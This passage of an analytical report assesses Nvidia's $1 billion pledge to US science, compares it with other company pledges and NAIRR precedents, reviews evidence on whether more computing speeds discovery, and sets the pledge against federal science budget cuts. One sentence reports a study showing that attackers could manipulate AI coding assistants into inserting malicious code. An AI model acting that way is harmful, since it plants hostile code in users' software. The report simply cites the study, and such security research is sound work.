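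Amazon's pledge is much smaller, but the company has published more about how it works. AWS's *Government Accelerator Initiatives* describes three programmes that each offer up to $50 million in cloud credits between 2026 and 2028. One is for federal science agencies and their partners. Another is for DOE and its laboratories, and AWS had already announced it as a separate Genesis Mission programme.

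To receive the credits, a federal agency must first have a contract to use Amazon's cloud, either directly or through another company. It then certifies that it has reached certain milestones in moving or modernising its systems, and Amazon adds the credits to its account the following month. Amazon calls the result "savings", but it seems closer to a rebate for government customers than to a research grant, since the agency has to become a customer and do some of the work first. The published steps are for federal agencies, so a university scientist would still have to find out whether and how the credits could reach a campus.

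These terms are not especially generous, but outsiders can use them to judge the offer. The credits are worth at most about $17 million a year, and only agencies that meet the conditions will receive any. Amazon lists training and technical help separately from the $50 million in credits. Nvidia appears to include staff and expertise in its $1 billion, so the two figures that the White House adds together don't measure the same thing.

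Google's offer falls between the two. Google Cloud (2026) had earlier promised researchers $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, which rules out counting staff time toward that sum. It is also unclear whether the $40 million is part of the $150 million that Google pledged in October.

### Two other billions

Nvidia has used the same $1 billion figure for very different deals. In January 2026 it announced an AI drug discovery laboratory with the pharmaceutical company Eli Lilly. The companies said they would jointly invest up to $1 billion in talent, infrastructure and computing over five years, although Quiver Quantitative's *Lilly and NVIDIA Collaborate to Launch AI Co-Innovation Lab* attributes the commitment to Eli Lilly alone. The laboratory will use BioNeMo, Nvidia's platform for AI in biology.

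Nothing indicates that Nvidia counts this laboratory toward its pledge to US science, although healthcare is one of the fields the pledge names. But the two commitments have nearly the same amount, period and components, which suggests that Nvidia may have added up the science pledge in a similar way, with people and machines in one total. The science pledge is firmer in one respect, since Nvidia has not put "up to" in front of the $1 billion. However, Eli Lilly is a commercial partner that can negotiate what it receives and hold Nvidia to a contract. American universities as a group have no such contract, and they are sharing a similar sum with quantum companies and cloud providers.

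The other deal was with Nokia, the Finnish telecommunications company. In October 2025, Nvidia said it would invest $1 billion in Nokia by buying shares. insideHPC reports that the partnership would also add Nvidia-powered products to Nokia's range of mobile network equipment. The Nokia deal was not a donation, and Huang used the same word, "investment", for the science pledge.

### What Nvidia has delivered since October

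As of early December, two months after the summit, Nvidia does not seem to have announced a grant, a call for proposals or a delivery of computing under the pledge. That isn't very surprising, since the commitment runs for five years and agreements with universities can take months to negotiate. But scientists who wanted to accept Nvidia's invitation to collaborate still had no published application process to follow.

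Nvidia has described plenty of work that might count toward the $1 billion. Buck mentioned a project with Argonne that cut the time for materials simulations, data collection and reporting from weeks to days. He also confirmed that Nvidia is part of the team building the digital twin of the SPARC fusion machine, which makes the match suggested by DOE's list of awards almost certain. Nvidia is contributing real expertise to these projects, but it has not said whether it counts their value toward the $1 billion, or whether it would have done the same work without the pledge.

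The largest release for scientists since the summit is probably Nemotron for Science, which NVIDIA introduced on 16 November 2026. It combines an open AI model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with scientific tests, a chemistry dataset and instructions for post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a trained model to particular tasks. The dataset, LitmusBench v0.2, has nearly 50,000 questions based on molecular properties and the results of drug-discovery experiments. A chemist could use them to train a model to predict whether a compound will dissolve or how the human body will process it, and then to test the model's predictions.

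Nvidia's summary of the release does not mention the pledge. Nemotron for Science would easily fit the White House's category of AI tools for science, and Argonne is already using Nemotron to build research agents. But Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre and several life-science companies are using it too, so it is hard to say how much of its value belongs to American science. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to give the model away, since it promotes the model for use on Nvidia hardware, from desktop machines to supercomputers. If Nvidia did count the model toward the pledge, the amount would depend heavily on the method used to value it. The cost of preparing the dataset might be modest, while an estimate of what thousands of users would have paid for the model could account for a large part of the $1 billion.

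### What would settle the value

Nvidia could answer most of these questions in a page or two. The most basic disclosure would be a table splitting the $1 billion among the three uses and, within each, among cash, hardware, computing time, software, staff and shares. It would also need to state the prices behind the figures, because the same servers would add more to the total at full list price than at the price a university normally pays.

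Nvidia would also have to say which work it had planned or announced before October 2026. Without a starting date and a list of exclusions, the company could meet much of the pledge by relabelling existing projects without outsiders knowing. For the quantum and cloud parts, the terms of each deal matter as much as its size, especially whether Nvidia receives shares, exclusive supply rights or a promise of future purchases.

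Ordinary financial reporting is unlikely to reveal any of this. At Nvidia's current rate of sales, $200 million a year is about 0.04% of revenue, so investors have little reason to ask Nvidia to report it separately. DOE might learn more while preparing its annual report to the president, but the public may never see that report.

For computing, the most informative figure would be the number of GPU-hours researchers use each year, broken down by chip type and institution. Nvidia can choose the price it assigns to an hour, but it would find it much harder to inflate the number of hours used. A university could also compare that number with what it gets from its own cluster or a national laboratory.

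## Whether more computing speeds up research

Supporters argue that researchers are short of computing and would discover more if they had more of it. The evidence for a shortage is fairly good, at least among researchers who study AI itself. The evidence that extra computing leads to discoveries is weaker and varies a lot by field.

### How short of computing researchers are

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions around the world in April 2024 about the computing resources they could use for a single project. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. One complained of waiting two or three days for a GPU. A professor at an American liberal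 arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four GPUs.

Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, Slack and word of mouth, so people unhappy with their access to GPUs may have been more likely to answer. But a larger survey of language AI researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), had similar results. Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people had about 86% of all the GPUs reported.

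Universities are also falling further behind companies. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that university clusters grow by about 18% a year, national systems by 43% and industrial ones by 78%. Over five years, those rates would multiply university computing by 2.3 and industrial computing by nearly 18. Catching up is expensive. Texas A&M University is spending $45 million on a system with 760 Nvidia GPUs, or about $59,000 per GPU. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) warns that hardware costs and the number of researchers who rely on shared computing are rising faster than public investment.

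Researchers can have less computing than OpenAI and still have enough, though. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey to ask about this, found that computing was usually a secondary problem. It surveyed more than 500 American AI researchers, mostly in 2022. Of these, 90% said that specialised talent was very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52% said the same about large amounts of computing. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and only a fifth said they would first buy computing. They also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing.

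Fewer than 2% of the people on this survey's original contact list responded, most of them in June 2022, before ChatGPT made large language models central to the field. Respondents would probably rank computing higher today. Even in 2022, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing, and the heaviest users were the most worried about future access. The results are consistent with a minority of the field badly needing more GPUs while most people in it need something else more.

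All three surveys covered people who build or study AI, but Nvidia also wants to help medicine and energy. For scientists in general, the best clue may be the record of ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates time on public supercomputers. In a round that closed in September 2024, ACCESS (2024) gave 90 large projects more than 4 million GPU-hours. The average project got 90% of what it had asked for, and ACCESS had time left over for more good proposals. Scientists may have kept their requests modest because they expected to be refused, and demand has probably grown since. Even so, that round is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage across all of science.

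Expertise can also partly replace hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to train Pythia-1B, a small language model, on four of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. It would take 41 days with ordinary settings but 18 with the best combination of known efficiency methods, making the experiment feasible for a better-equipped university group. A laboratory that didn't know about these methods would need more than twice as many GPUs to finish as quickly.

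### What companies delivered through the NAIRR pilot

The closest precedent for Nvidia's offer to universities is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which NSF launched in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 companies and non-profits. Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages. Reviewers assess it, and a committee with members from every provider matches the successful projects to machines. Researchers must use their allocation within 12 months and make their results openly available.

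Nvidia offered time on DGX Cloud, its service for renting AI supercomputers, and its AI Enterprise software, according to NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. Press reports at the time put the value at $30 million over two years. That is $15 million a year, compared with $200 million a year for the new pledge. The cloud provider Voltage Park promised a million hours on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). At $3 an hour, this would be worth about $3 million.

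Scientists sent more than 150 submissions to the NAIRR pilot's first call, according to Antypas (2024) in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*. NSF and DOE initially chose 35 projects. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects* reports that 27 would run on NSF-funded systems and eight on DOE-supported ones, so the pilot began on public machines despite the attention its corporate partners received.

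The companies' share grew later. Antypas (2025) reports in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. Government machines supported 266 projects and industry supported 172, with some using both. Antypas, who directed the NSF office in charge, said that 80% of the partners' resources were "engaged and being utilized". That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean researchers had received 80% of the promised value. NSF does not seem to have published a comparison of what each company pledged and what it delivered.

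Nvidia said in June 2026 that it had given each team at least four DGX nodes for at least a month, with technical help. A DGX node normally has eight GPUs, so the minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours, far more than the typical respondent to Khandelwal's survey could use. A month with that many GPUs could allow a group that has only ever had four to run a new kind of experiment.

But by January 2026 Nvidia's offer was no longer open. A presentation for applicants by Dahan (2026), *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, listed DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause", without giving a reason. Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still available, as were the public machines. The simplest explanation is that Nvidia's two-year commitment had ended. Demand may also have contributed. FedScoop reported that in November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors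 that "the clouds are sold out" and that customers were fully using even older generations of Nvidia's GPUs.

The pause matters for the new pledge because a research programme can outlast a company's offer. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 on donated GPUs may not finish before 2032, when Nvidia's five-year commitment will have ended.

The public side of NAIRR is becoming permanent. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF says the centre will run the application portal, connect providers and train users. It also says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects. The award is mainly for coordination, so NAIRR will still need agencies and companies to supply most of the computing.

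Nvidia's pledge could make a large difference here. The public systems on Dahan's list include about 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation. At $3 per GPU-hour, a fifth of the pledge would rent more than that for five years. NAIRR's researchers also generally have to share the public GPUs with other users. *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the effect of sharing. It counted about 29,000 GPUs on the pilot's machines, but AI projects had only about 3.3 million GPU- or node-hours on them. Even if every hour was on a six-GPU node, that is less than a tenth of what the GPUs could provide in a year.

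More capacity would not automatically reach the researchers who have the least access to computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of NSF's shared national systems from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. These universities have more scientists who need large machines, but they also have staff who know how to apply for time on them.

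### Donated supercomputers during the pandemic

In March 2020, the White House, DOE, NSF and IBM took about a week to set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which offered donated computing to researchers studying the virus. Brase and colleagues (2022), who helped to run it, describe it in *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*. The consortium grew to 43 members, including Nvidia, and had roughly 600 petaflops of computing. Researchers applied through one website, and the members matched approved projects to machines and experts. The consortium supported more than 100 projects, including studies of how the virus's proteins move, how droplets spread indoors and which existing drugs might block infection.

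The consortium succeeded in distributing computing, but treatments that reached patients because of it are hard to find. Just before it began, a team at Oak Ridge used the Summit supercomputer to test about 8,000 compounds in simulation and picked out 77 that might bind to the virus. A shortlist like this can save chemists a lot of time, but researchers still have to test the compounds in cells, then animals, then people. In November 2020 the consortium began to favour projects that could help patients within about six months, which suggests that its members had noticed the problem.

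Faster computers would have done little to speed up the Covid-19 advances that saved the most lives. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Manufacturing, trials and review took up almost all of the eleven months in between. Doctors learned from a large British clinical trial that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

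The consortium's work may still have been worth the cost, since the machines already existed and some projects improved scientists' understanding of the virus in ways that could help with the next one. But even though the pandemic made quick results urgent, researchers mostly produced knowledge and candidates for further testing.

### What extra computing has produced

Few studies come close to comparing similar researchers when some get more computing and others don't. Apon and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output*, compared American universities with and without large computers of their own. Chemistry, physics and civil engineering departments produced research more efficiently at universities that had them, but computer science and economics departments did not. History departments were also more efficient at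 those universities, although few historians need a supercomputer, so universities with supercomputers may be better run or richer in ways that the study did not capture.

Accounts of the NAIRR pilot rely on examples. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says that many teams did work that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible. That is plausible, but NSF would have to follow the unsuccessful applicants to find out how many managed without its help. In one example, researchers at Cornell University built a simulated environment to test whether AI can untie knots, and found that it gets worse as the knots become more complex. In another, a group at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. Both are real findings about AI itself, a field whose experiments run on computers.

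In a chemistry project that Nvidia describes, a University of Michigan team built MIST, a family of models that predict the properties of molecules, to look for materials that store energy. The team used a cluster of 40 Nvidia GPUs through NAIRR, plus 200,000 GPU-hours on Argonne's Polaris supercomputer. If the team had the cluster for a month, Polaris provided about seven times as much computing as the cluster. MIST matches or beats the best earlier models on many standard tests, but whether it leads to a better battery depends on what chemists make with it.

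The most striking figure in Nvidia's account comes from BEACON, an outbreak-monitoring system at Boston University that doctors and officials already use. Ioannis Paschalidis, who directs the university's Hariri Institute for Computing, says that a report that used to take experts several hours now takes about two minutes. Writing reports faster would speed up the response to an outbreak only if officials had been waiting for them.

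Results from the Genesis Mission are even more preliminary, since DOE chose most of its projects only in July 2026. Gil's statement that the Phase II teams have already shown what is possible is a judgement rather than a measured result. Nvidia makes a more specific claim, that its Argonne project cut work on materials from weeks to days. This claim would be more informative if it included how many experiments the laboratory now completes and how many produce a useful material.

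Fermilab is another of Nvidia's examples. Constantin reports that in September 2026 the company's quantum software cut the laboratory's design work. Finishing a design sooner could let engineers try more designs, but they still have to build and test the hardware, so the saving applies to one step. The example is also better evidence for improving software than for adding GPUs.

### More papers and more discoveries

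Hao and colleagues (2026) conducted the best large study of AI's effect on science, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*. They used a language model to find research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier.

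Giving a scientist AI won't necessarily triple her output. Early adopters of new methods may already be more ambitious, better funded or in faster-moving fields, and a study of published papers can't fully separate those differences from the effect of AI. The figures also cover AI methods from several decades, many of which need little computing.

Hao and colleagues also found that science as a whole became narrower. AI research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. This is probably because AI works best where there is already a lot of data, which draws scientists to established questions. Each scientist can gain by moving to those questions, but some unusual ones then go unstudied. A large gift of AI computing could strengthen this tendency, unless the donor reserves some of it for neglected subjects.

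Paper counts also became a worse guide to discovery once AI could write. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) examined about two million preprints, papers that scientists post before journal review. Authors who seemed to have started using language models posted roughly a third more papers on one major server and over half more on two others. Sophisticated prose went with a better chance of journal publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in papers written with it. Some of the additional papers are surely good, especially those from scientists who had struggled to write in English, but journals and reviewers have to read all of them.

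Studies that count discoveries directly would be more convincing, but the best-known one has been discredited. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they received an AI tool. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

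### Mathematics and cryptography

AI has produced some major discoveries. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model, Claude. Understanding AI described the work in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. An expert had to guide the approach, although Alpöge says Claude was well ahead of him by the end.

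The cost is clearer for a July result in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, roughly what a university might pay to employ a junior researcher for a year.

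These cases are strong evidence for the supporters' first premise, that AI can greatly speed up discovery. They also suggest that extra computing will help most where both the search and the checking happen on computers, as in mathematics. A mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or book time on a telescope, and a computer can check a formal proof, so more computing can lead quite directly to more results.

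These researchers had a leading AI model and enough money to run it for a long time. The $100,000 excludes the cost of training the model. A university mathematician doing similar work would therefore need access to such a model more than her own cluster. The pledges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem better suited to providing that access than Nvidia's. Academics could instead use Nvidia's GPUs to run open models or train specialised ones like MIST.

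### What else holds research back

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, also applies to research projects. If computing takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose a biologist spends 20% of a project waiting for calculations. Even if the calculations became instantaneous, she would finish only 1.25 times as fast. Faster computing could double her speed only if it originally took up at least half of her time.

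Many scientists spend much of the rest of their time preparing data. When the NAIRR pilot asked researchers about their obstacles, Antypas reports, they named a lack of large datasets in their field, the work of cleaning data, and the difficulty of using private or sensitive data safely. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, also found that institutions struggle to share protected data, which severely limits its use in AI research. A hospital that can't legally send its scans to a cloud provider can't use credits there to analyze them. DOE evidently sees the problem, since it says one of its Phase II teams will expand the database of RNA structures fivefold before anyone can train better models on it.

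Research is also limited by staff and their time. After working with NAIRR teams for two years, OpenMined, a non-profit that helps researchers use private data, concluded in *Two Years In* that listing resources on a website was not enough because researchers needed training and direct help. Allen and Taufer add that scientists have to find time to apply. DOE opened its $293 million Genesis Mission call in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later, which favoured universities that already had teams, partners and administrators in place. Nvidia's engineers could help with the technical work, and a simple application process would reduce the time and administrative work needed to apply.

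In materials science and biology, laboratory testing may matter most. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days from computer predictions. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. The lab's automated analysis had misidentified much of what the robots made. A larger computer would have supplied more predictions, but the lab was already having trouble checking the ones it had.

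AI can also ease some of these limits. Berkeley's Phase II project aims to run particle accelerators autonomously, which could allow more experiments on each machine, and a chemist can use a good model to decide which nine of ten compounds to skip. Both uses also require instruments and people that can act on the computing's output.

### Doubling the productivity of American science

DOE's goal is for the Genesis Mission to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which requires growth of about 7% a year. Productivity is output divided by input, so DOE would have to choose what to count as each. It does not seem to have published a measure or a baseline.

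Papers per scientist would be the easiest measure of productivity and probably the worst. If the link that Hao and colleagues found between using AI and publishing more papers were entirely causal, DOE could reach its goal by getting enough scientists to use AI, even if they made no more discoveries than before. Citations have a similar problem, because scientists in a crowded field cite one another more. Discoveries per dollar would be closer to what people care about, but that ratio can rise even when the number of discoveries falls. If funding fell by half and discoveries fell by a quarter, discoveries per dollar would rise by 50%.

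Economists have tried to measure research output by its effects. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided American productivity growth by the effective number of researchers and found that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. This measure is crude and would be of little use for judging a ten-year programme, because a discovery can take decades to affect the economy. But it shows how much the baseline matters. If the decline continued, research productivity in ten years would be about 59% of today's level. Doubling today's level would then require 3.4 times what the trend predicts, while doubling what the trend predicts would leave productivity only 17% above today's level.

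DOE could avoid some of these problems by setting targets for particular fields, such as the time from a material's first prediction to a confirmed sample, or the number of usable experiments per week on an X-ray source. These targets are narrower than doubling the productivity of American science, but people could agree on whether DOE had met them.

It could also find out how much of any improvement was due to the programme. DOE turned down the great majority of the first year's proposals, so many teams must have just missed, and they could be compared with teams that were narrowly accepted. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used this kind of comparison on DOE's grants to small companies and found that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. A similar study of the Genesis Mission would measure the combined effect of money, partners and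 computing. To isolate the effect of computing, DOE or Nvidia could offer GPU time by lottery to applicants whom reviewers had rated about equally, then follow the winners and losers for several years.

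## Whether company pledges make up for federal cuts

Congress has so far rejected most of the cuts to research that Trump has requested. Research has still lost money because agencies do not always award what Congress gives them. The size of any gap for Nvidia to fill therefore depends on whether one counts what the president requests, what Congress appropriates or what agencies spend, which can differ by billions of dollars in a single year. Nvidia made its pledge a week into fiscal year 2027, which began in October.

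### Requests and appropriations

For 2026 the administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF and $28.4 billion for NIH, cuts of 57% and 39% from 2025. Congress gave them $8.75 billion and $47.2 billion, according to a budget table from George Mason University. The administration requested $7.1 billion for DOE's Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Congress provided $8.25 billion. (A summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats gives $8.4 billion, but later congressional documents use the lower figure.) The administration also sought to cut NASA's science programmes by 47%, according to the grant-writing company Granted AI, but Congress refused.

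Enacted budgets for 2026 therefore stayed close to 2025 levels, before adjusting for inflation. But NSF lost $310 million, more than Nvidia would give to all of science in a year.

In April 2026 the administration again requested cuts, though the cut for NIH was much smaller than before. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) found reductions in nearly every major account that research universities care about. The table compares the four budgets with Nvidia's pledge, assuming Nvidia spreads it evenly at $200 million a year.

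| Budget (billions of dollars) | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Requested cut for 2027 | $200 million as share of 2026 budget | $200 million as share of requested cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 3.9 | 8.75 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 2.3% | 4% |
| NIH | 28.4 | 47.2 | 41.4 | 5.8 | 0.4% | 3% |
| DOE Office of Science | 7.1 | 8.25 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 2.4% | 18% |
| NASA science | About 3.9 | About 7.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.7% | 6% |
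| All four | 43.2 | 71.5 | 56.4 | 15.1 | 0.3% | 1.3% |

These percentages overstate the pledge's contribution. Each row is calculated as if the whole $200 million went to scientists whom that agency funds, at full stated value, but some of it is meant for quantum computing and cloud providers. Even if all eleven companies delivered their entire $2.4 billion in one year, the total would equal only about 16% of the requested cut.

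Congress may well refuse most of this cut too. In the spring, House Republicans proposed $7 billion for NSF and roughly $6 billion for NASA science (McKenzie, 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). Nvidia's $200 million would be about 11% of the House's proposed cut to NSF and 15% of its proposed cut to NASA science. The House bill would increase funding for DOE's Office of Science to $8.53 billion.

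The Senate's Republican-led appropriations committee was more generous. On 12 November it published drafts with modest increases for NASA science and for NSF, which would get $8.8 billion, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). Four days later it released its version of the bill that funds NIH (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The House committee had approved its version in June on a party-line vote, which made passage by the full House uncertain, according to *News from the Hill* (Association for Clinical and Translational Science, 2026).

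Trump made both requests before Nvidia's pledge, so the pledge can't have prompted them. The senators proposed their increases five weeks after it. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* bases its case for NSF's budget partly on quantum science and AI. Enthusiasm for these fields may be helping the public budget for now, but officials could still use company pledges to justify cuts in a later year, as some fear.

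### Money that agencies did not award

Money appropriated by Congress doesn't help scientists until an agency awards it. During fiscal year 2025, agencies cancelled thousands of grants and made fewer new ones than usual, according to APS News (2026), published by the American Physical Society. In 2026, NSF and NIH were making awards even more slowly. By about April, NIH had made some 10,000 awards, compared with around 18,000 by the same point in earlier years.

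Paying for several years of a grant at once can reduce the number of awards an agency makes, but it can't fully explain the drop at NIH, where the total value of awards was down by a similar amount. Agencies can also catch up before the fiscal year ends on 30 September, so a count from April doesn't measure how much funding research lost over the full year. Money that arrives late is still worth less, because a laboratory that waits six months for a grant may have to lay off a technician who may not come back.

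At NASA, managers acted on a budget Congress had not passed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill* describes a report by Democrats on the House Science Committee, which found that in 2025 NASA was implementing the president's 2026 request in "concrete and formal ways". The Federation calls these cuts illegal. The report comes from the opposition party, but it is consistent with what happened to the AXIS telescope, whose engineers NASA reassigned before Congress had voted. A president's budget request can therefore take partial effect even if Congress rejects it.

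### Kratsios's testimony in July

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios appeared at a House Science Committee hearing held to assess the 2027 budget request, according to the committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). He said overall federal funding for research would decline in 2027. His statement is best read as describing the administration's plan, since Congress had not yet set the budget and the Senate's drafts would now increase funding for some agencies.

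Lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF was holding up, and about large gaps between 2026 spending plans and the sums allocated so far. He replied that he did not know the specifics and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds, Scientific American reported.

That answer might explain why NSF rejects more proposals, but it is a poor explanation for delays after a proposal has passed review, which Lofgren had complained about at the same hearing. The grants held up at one agency in one year were worth about as much as Nvidia's entire five-year pledge.

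The members also pressed him on a proposed rule from the White House budget office that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists had objected, including several Nobel laureates. Kratsios said the change was necessary because fewer grants now supported groundbreaking or unusual ideas, and that NSF's awards would still be based on merit. Appointees could conceivably pick bolder projects than a cautious panel would, but they could also choose for political reasons, and the rule would remove the reviewers best placed to object.

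### What computing can and cannot replace

In the table, a dollar from Nvidia counts the same as a dollar from NSF, which favors Nvidia. A federal grant can pay for a doctoral student, a technician, chemicals, microscope repairs and a share of the building's running costs. Compute credits pay for none of these. They replace grant money only where a scientist would otherwise have spent it on computing. For example, a group that had budgeted $30,000 for cloud services and receives free GPU time can spend that money on something else.

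Universities also need people to use the computing power, and these are often students funded by federal grants. If NSF funds fewer students, fewer people will be able to use Nvidia's GPUs.

The cuts and the gifts also fall in different places. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) breaks down the Office of Science by programme:

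| DOE programme | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | $1,116 million | $1,104 million | −1% |
| Fusion | $806 million | $755 million | −6% |
| Nuclear physics | $866 million | $791 million | −9% |
| High-energy physics | $1,235 million | $1,120 million | −9% |
| Basic energy sciences (materials and chemistry) | $2,678 million | $2,146 million | −20% |
| Biological and environmental research | $854 million | $396 million | −54% |

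The administration's budget request would spare computing, which Nvidia is best able to supply, and cut most deeply in areas where Nvidia has least to offer. In biological and environmental research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the request has no money for the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility. The facility measures clouds, sunlight and particles in the air. A better AI model of clouds would need those measurements, and more GPUs couldn't replace a year of missing data.

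Other agencies would face similar cuts. NSF's directorate for mathematics and physical sciences would lose 67% of its funding and geosciences 58%, and the directorate for social and behavioural science would close. NASA would end 40 missions that the administration considers low priority, according to the University of Washington's *Administration Releases FY2027 Budget Proposal* (2026). Free GPUs would help some mathematicians and physicists a great deal. But the cancelled space missions would mostly have produced new data, and Nvidia has not offered to launch missions to collect it.

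Nvidia's pledge may be most likely to overlap with NIH funding, because healthcare is one of the fields Nvidia names and biologists increasingly use AI. But NIH also has by far the largest of the four budgets, so the pledge is smallest relative to it.

### Where the Genesis money comes from

Most of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion does not seem to be an addition to federal science funding. Kratsios told the committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and the administration wants to cut both NSF and NASA's science programmes by about half. If the full $5 billion were new money, it would offset a third of the requested cut for 2027, at least on paper. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes a push to "steer" federal science funding toward AI, which seems accurate.

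NSF's $400 million commitment to remote-controlled laboratories comes to $100 million a year, or about 1% of its current budget. If Congress accepted the 2027 budget request, the same commitment would take up 2.5% of the reduced budget, and all other research would have to absorb more of the cut.

Some of the commitments are also vague. AIP reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, estimated that his agency would contribute over $100 million in "the next few years". NASA says it is "exploring" how its missions, data and expertise can help. NASA's existing datasets may be very valuable to AI researchers, but sharing them doesn't replace a research budget.

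The administration did ask for dedicated money at DOE, requesting $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum that would oversee the Genesis Mission. Two congressional accounts differ on where the money would come from. The House committee's document says the request "reallocated" the sum from the Office of Science. The Congressional Research Service says it would come from 2021 infrastructure act money that DOE had not yet committed.

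The new office would give science $1.2 billion in new infrastructure money, but a $1.1 billion cut to the Office of Science would cancel nearly all the benefit to scientists. Total funding for DOE's science offices would rise by only $116 million, or 1.4%. House appropriators instead left the new office unfunded and raised the Office of Science's budget.

That left the programme short of its own money, and Donovan, the former OSTP official, says DOE is filling the gap from its existing science programmes. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He has also spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

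The two men may partly disagree about what counts as diverting money. If DOE spends part of its physics budget on physics projects that use AI, Gil could fairly say that the money is still going to physics, while a physicist whose work has no use for AI could just as fairly say that she has less funding to apply for. Comparing DOE's ordinary grants in each field before and after November 2025 would help settle this, but DOE does not seem to have published such a comparison.

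The amounts so far are modest. The $293 million that DOE offered in its first call equals 3.6% of one year's budget for the Office of Science, and at least some of it will be paid out over several years. One award, for AI in nuclear energy, is $60 million over three years, which would leave an average of about $840,000 for each of the other 277 projects. The $293 million is a larger share of the money open to competition, though, because much of the office's budget runs laboratories and large instruments.

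### A survey of ecologists and marine scientists

Budget figures can't show what happens inside laboratories. The American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026) asked scientific society members in ecology, evolution and marine science about the effects of federal policies since Trump took office in January 2025. These fields depend heavily on public money and have little to gain from GPUs alone. The societies emailed the survey to their members in June 2026, and respondents could call an effect positive, neutral or negative.

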